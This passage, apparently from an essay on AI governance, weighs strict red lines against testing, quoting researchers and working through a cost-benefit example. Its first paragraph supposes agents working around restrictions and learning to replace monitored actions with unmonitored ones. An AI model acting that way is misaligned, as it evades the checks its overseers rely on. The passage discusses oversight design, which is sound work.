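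Such a rule could also apply to individual agents. An operator's software could count each time an agent works around a restriction, from the day it enters service. After the third time, the software would cut off the agent's internet access until a person has read the log. Some of the agents it stops will only have followed confusing instructions, and their users will lose time. An agent might also learn to replace the actions the software counts with similar ones that aren't counted.

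AI researchers disagree about strict red lines. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one participant warned that "setting red lines too early could handicap beneficial development." Another said that the more concrete a line is, the less it has to do with the danger that prompted it. A former researcher at a leading laboratory called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy."

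How strict a line should be depends largely on how bad the worst mistakes would be. Suppose 100 models pass a threshold in a year and five of them are dangerous. Delaying a model to make it safe loses society 10 units of benefit, so delaying all 100 loses 1,000. Testing them first loses 1 unit per model and finds four of the five dangerous ones. Only those four then need a delay, for a total loss of 140. If a dangerous model would do 150 units of harm, delaying everything prevents 750 units of harm, less than the 1,000 it loses, while testing prevents 600 and loses only 140. But if a dangerous model would do 1,000 units of harm, the strict rule is better, because the one model that testing misses does more harm than the 860 units that testing saves.
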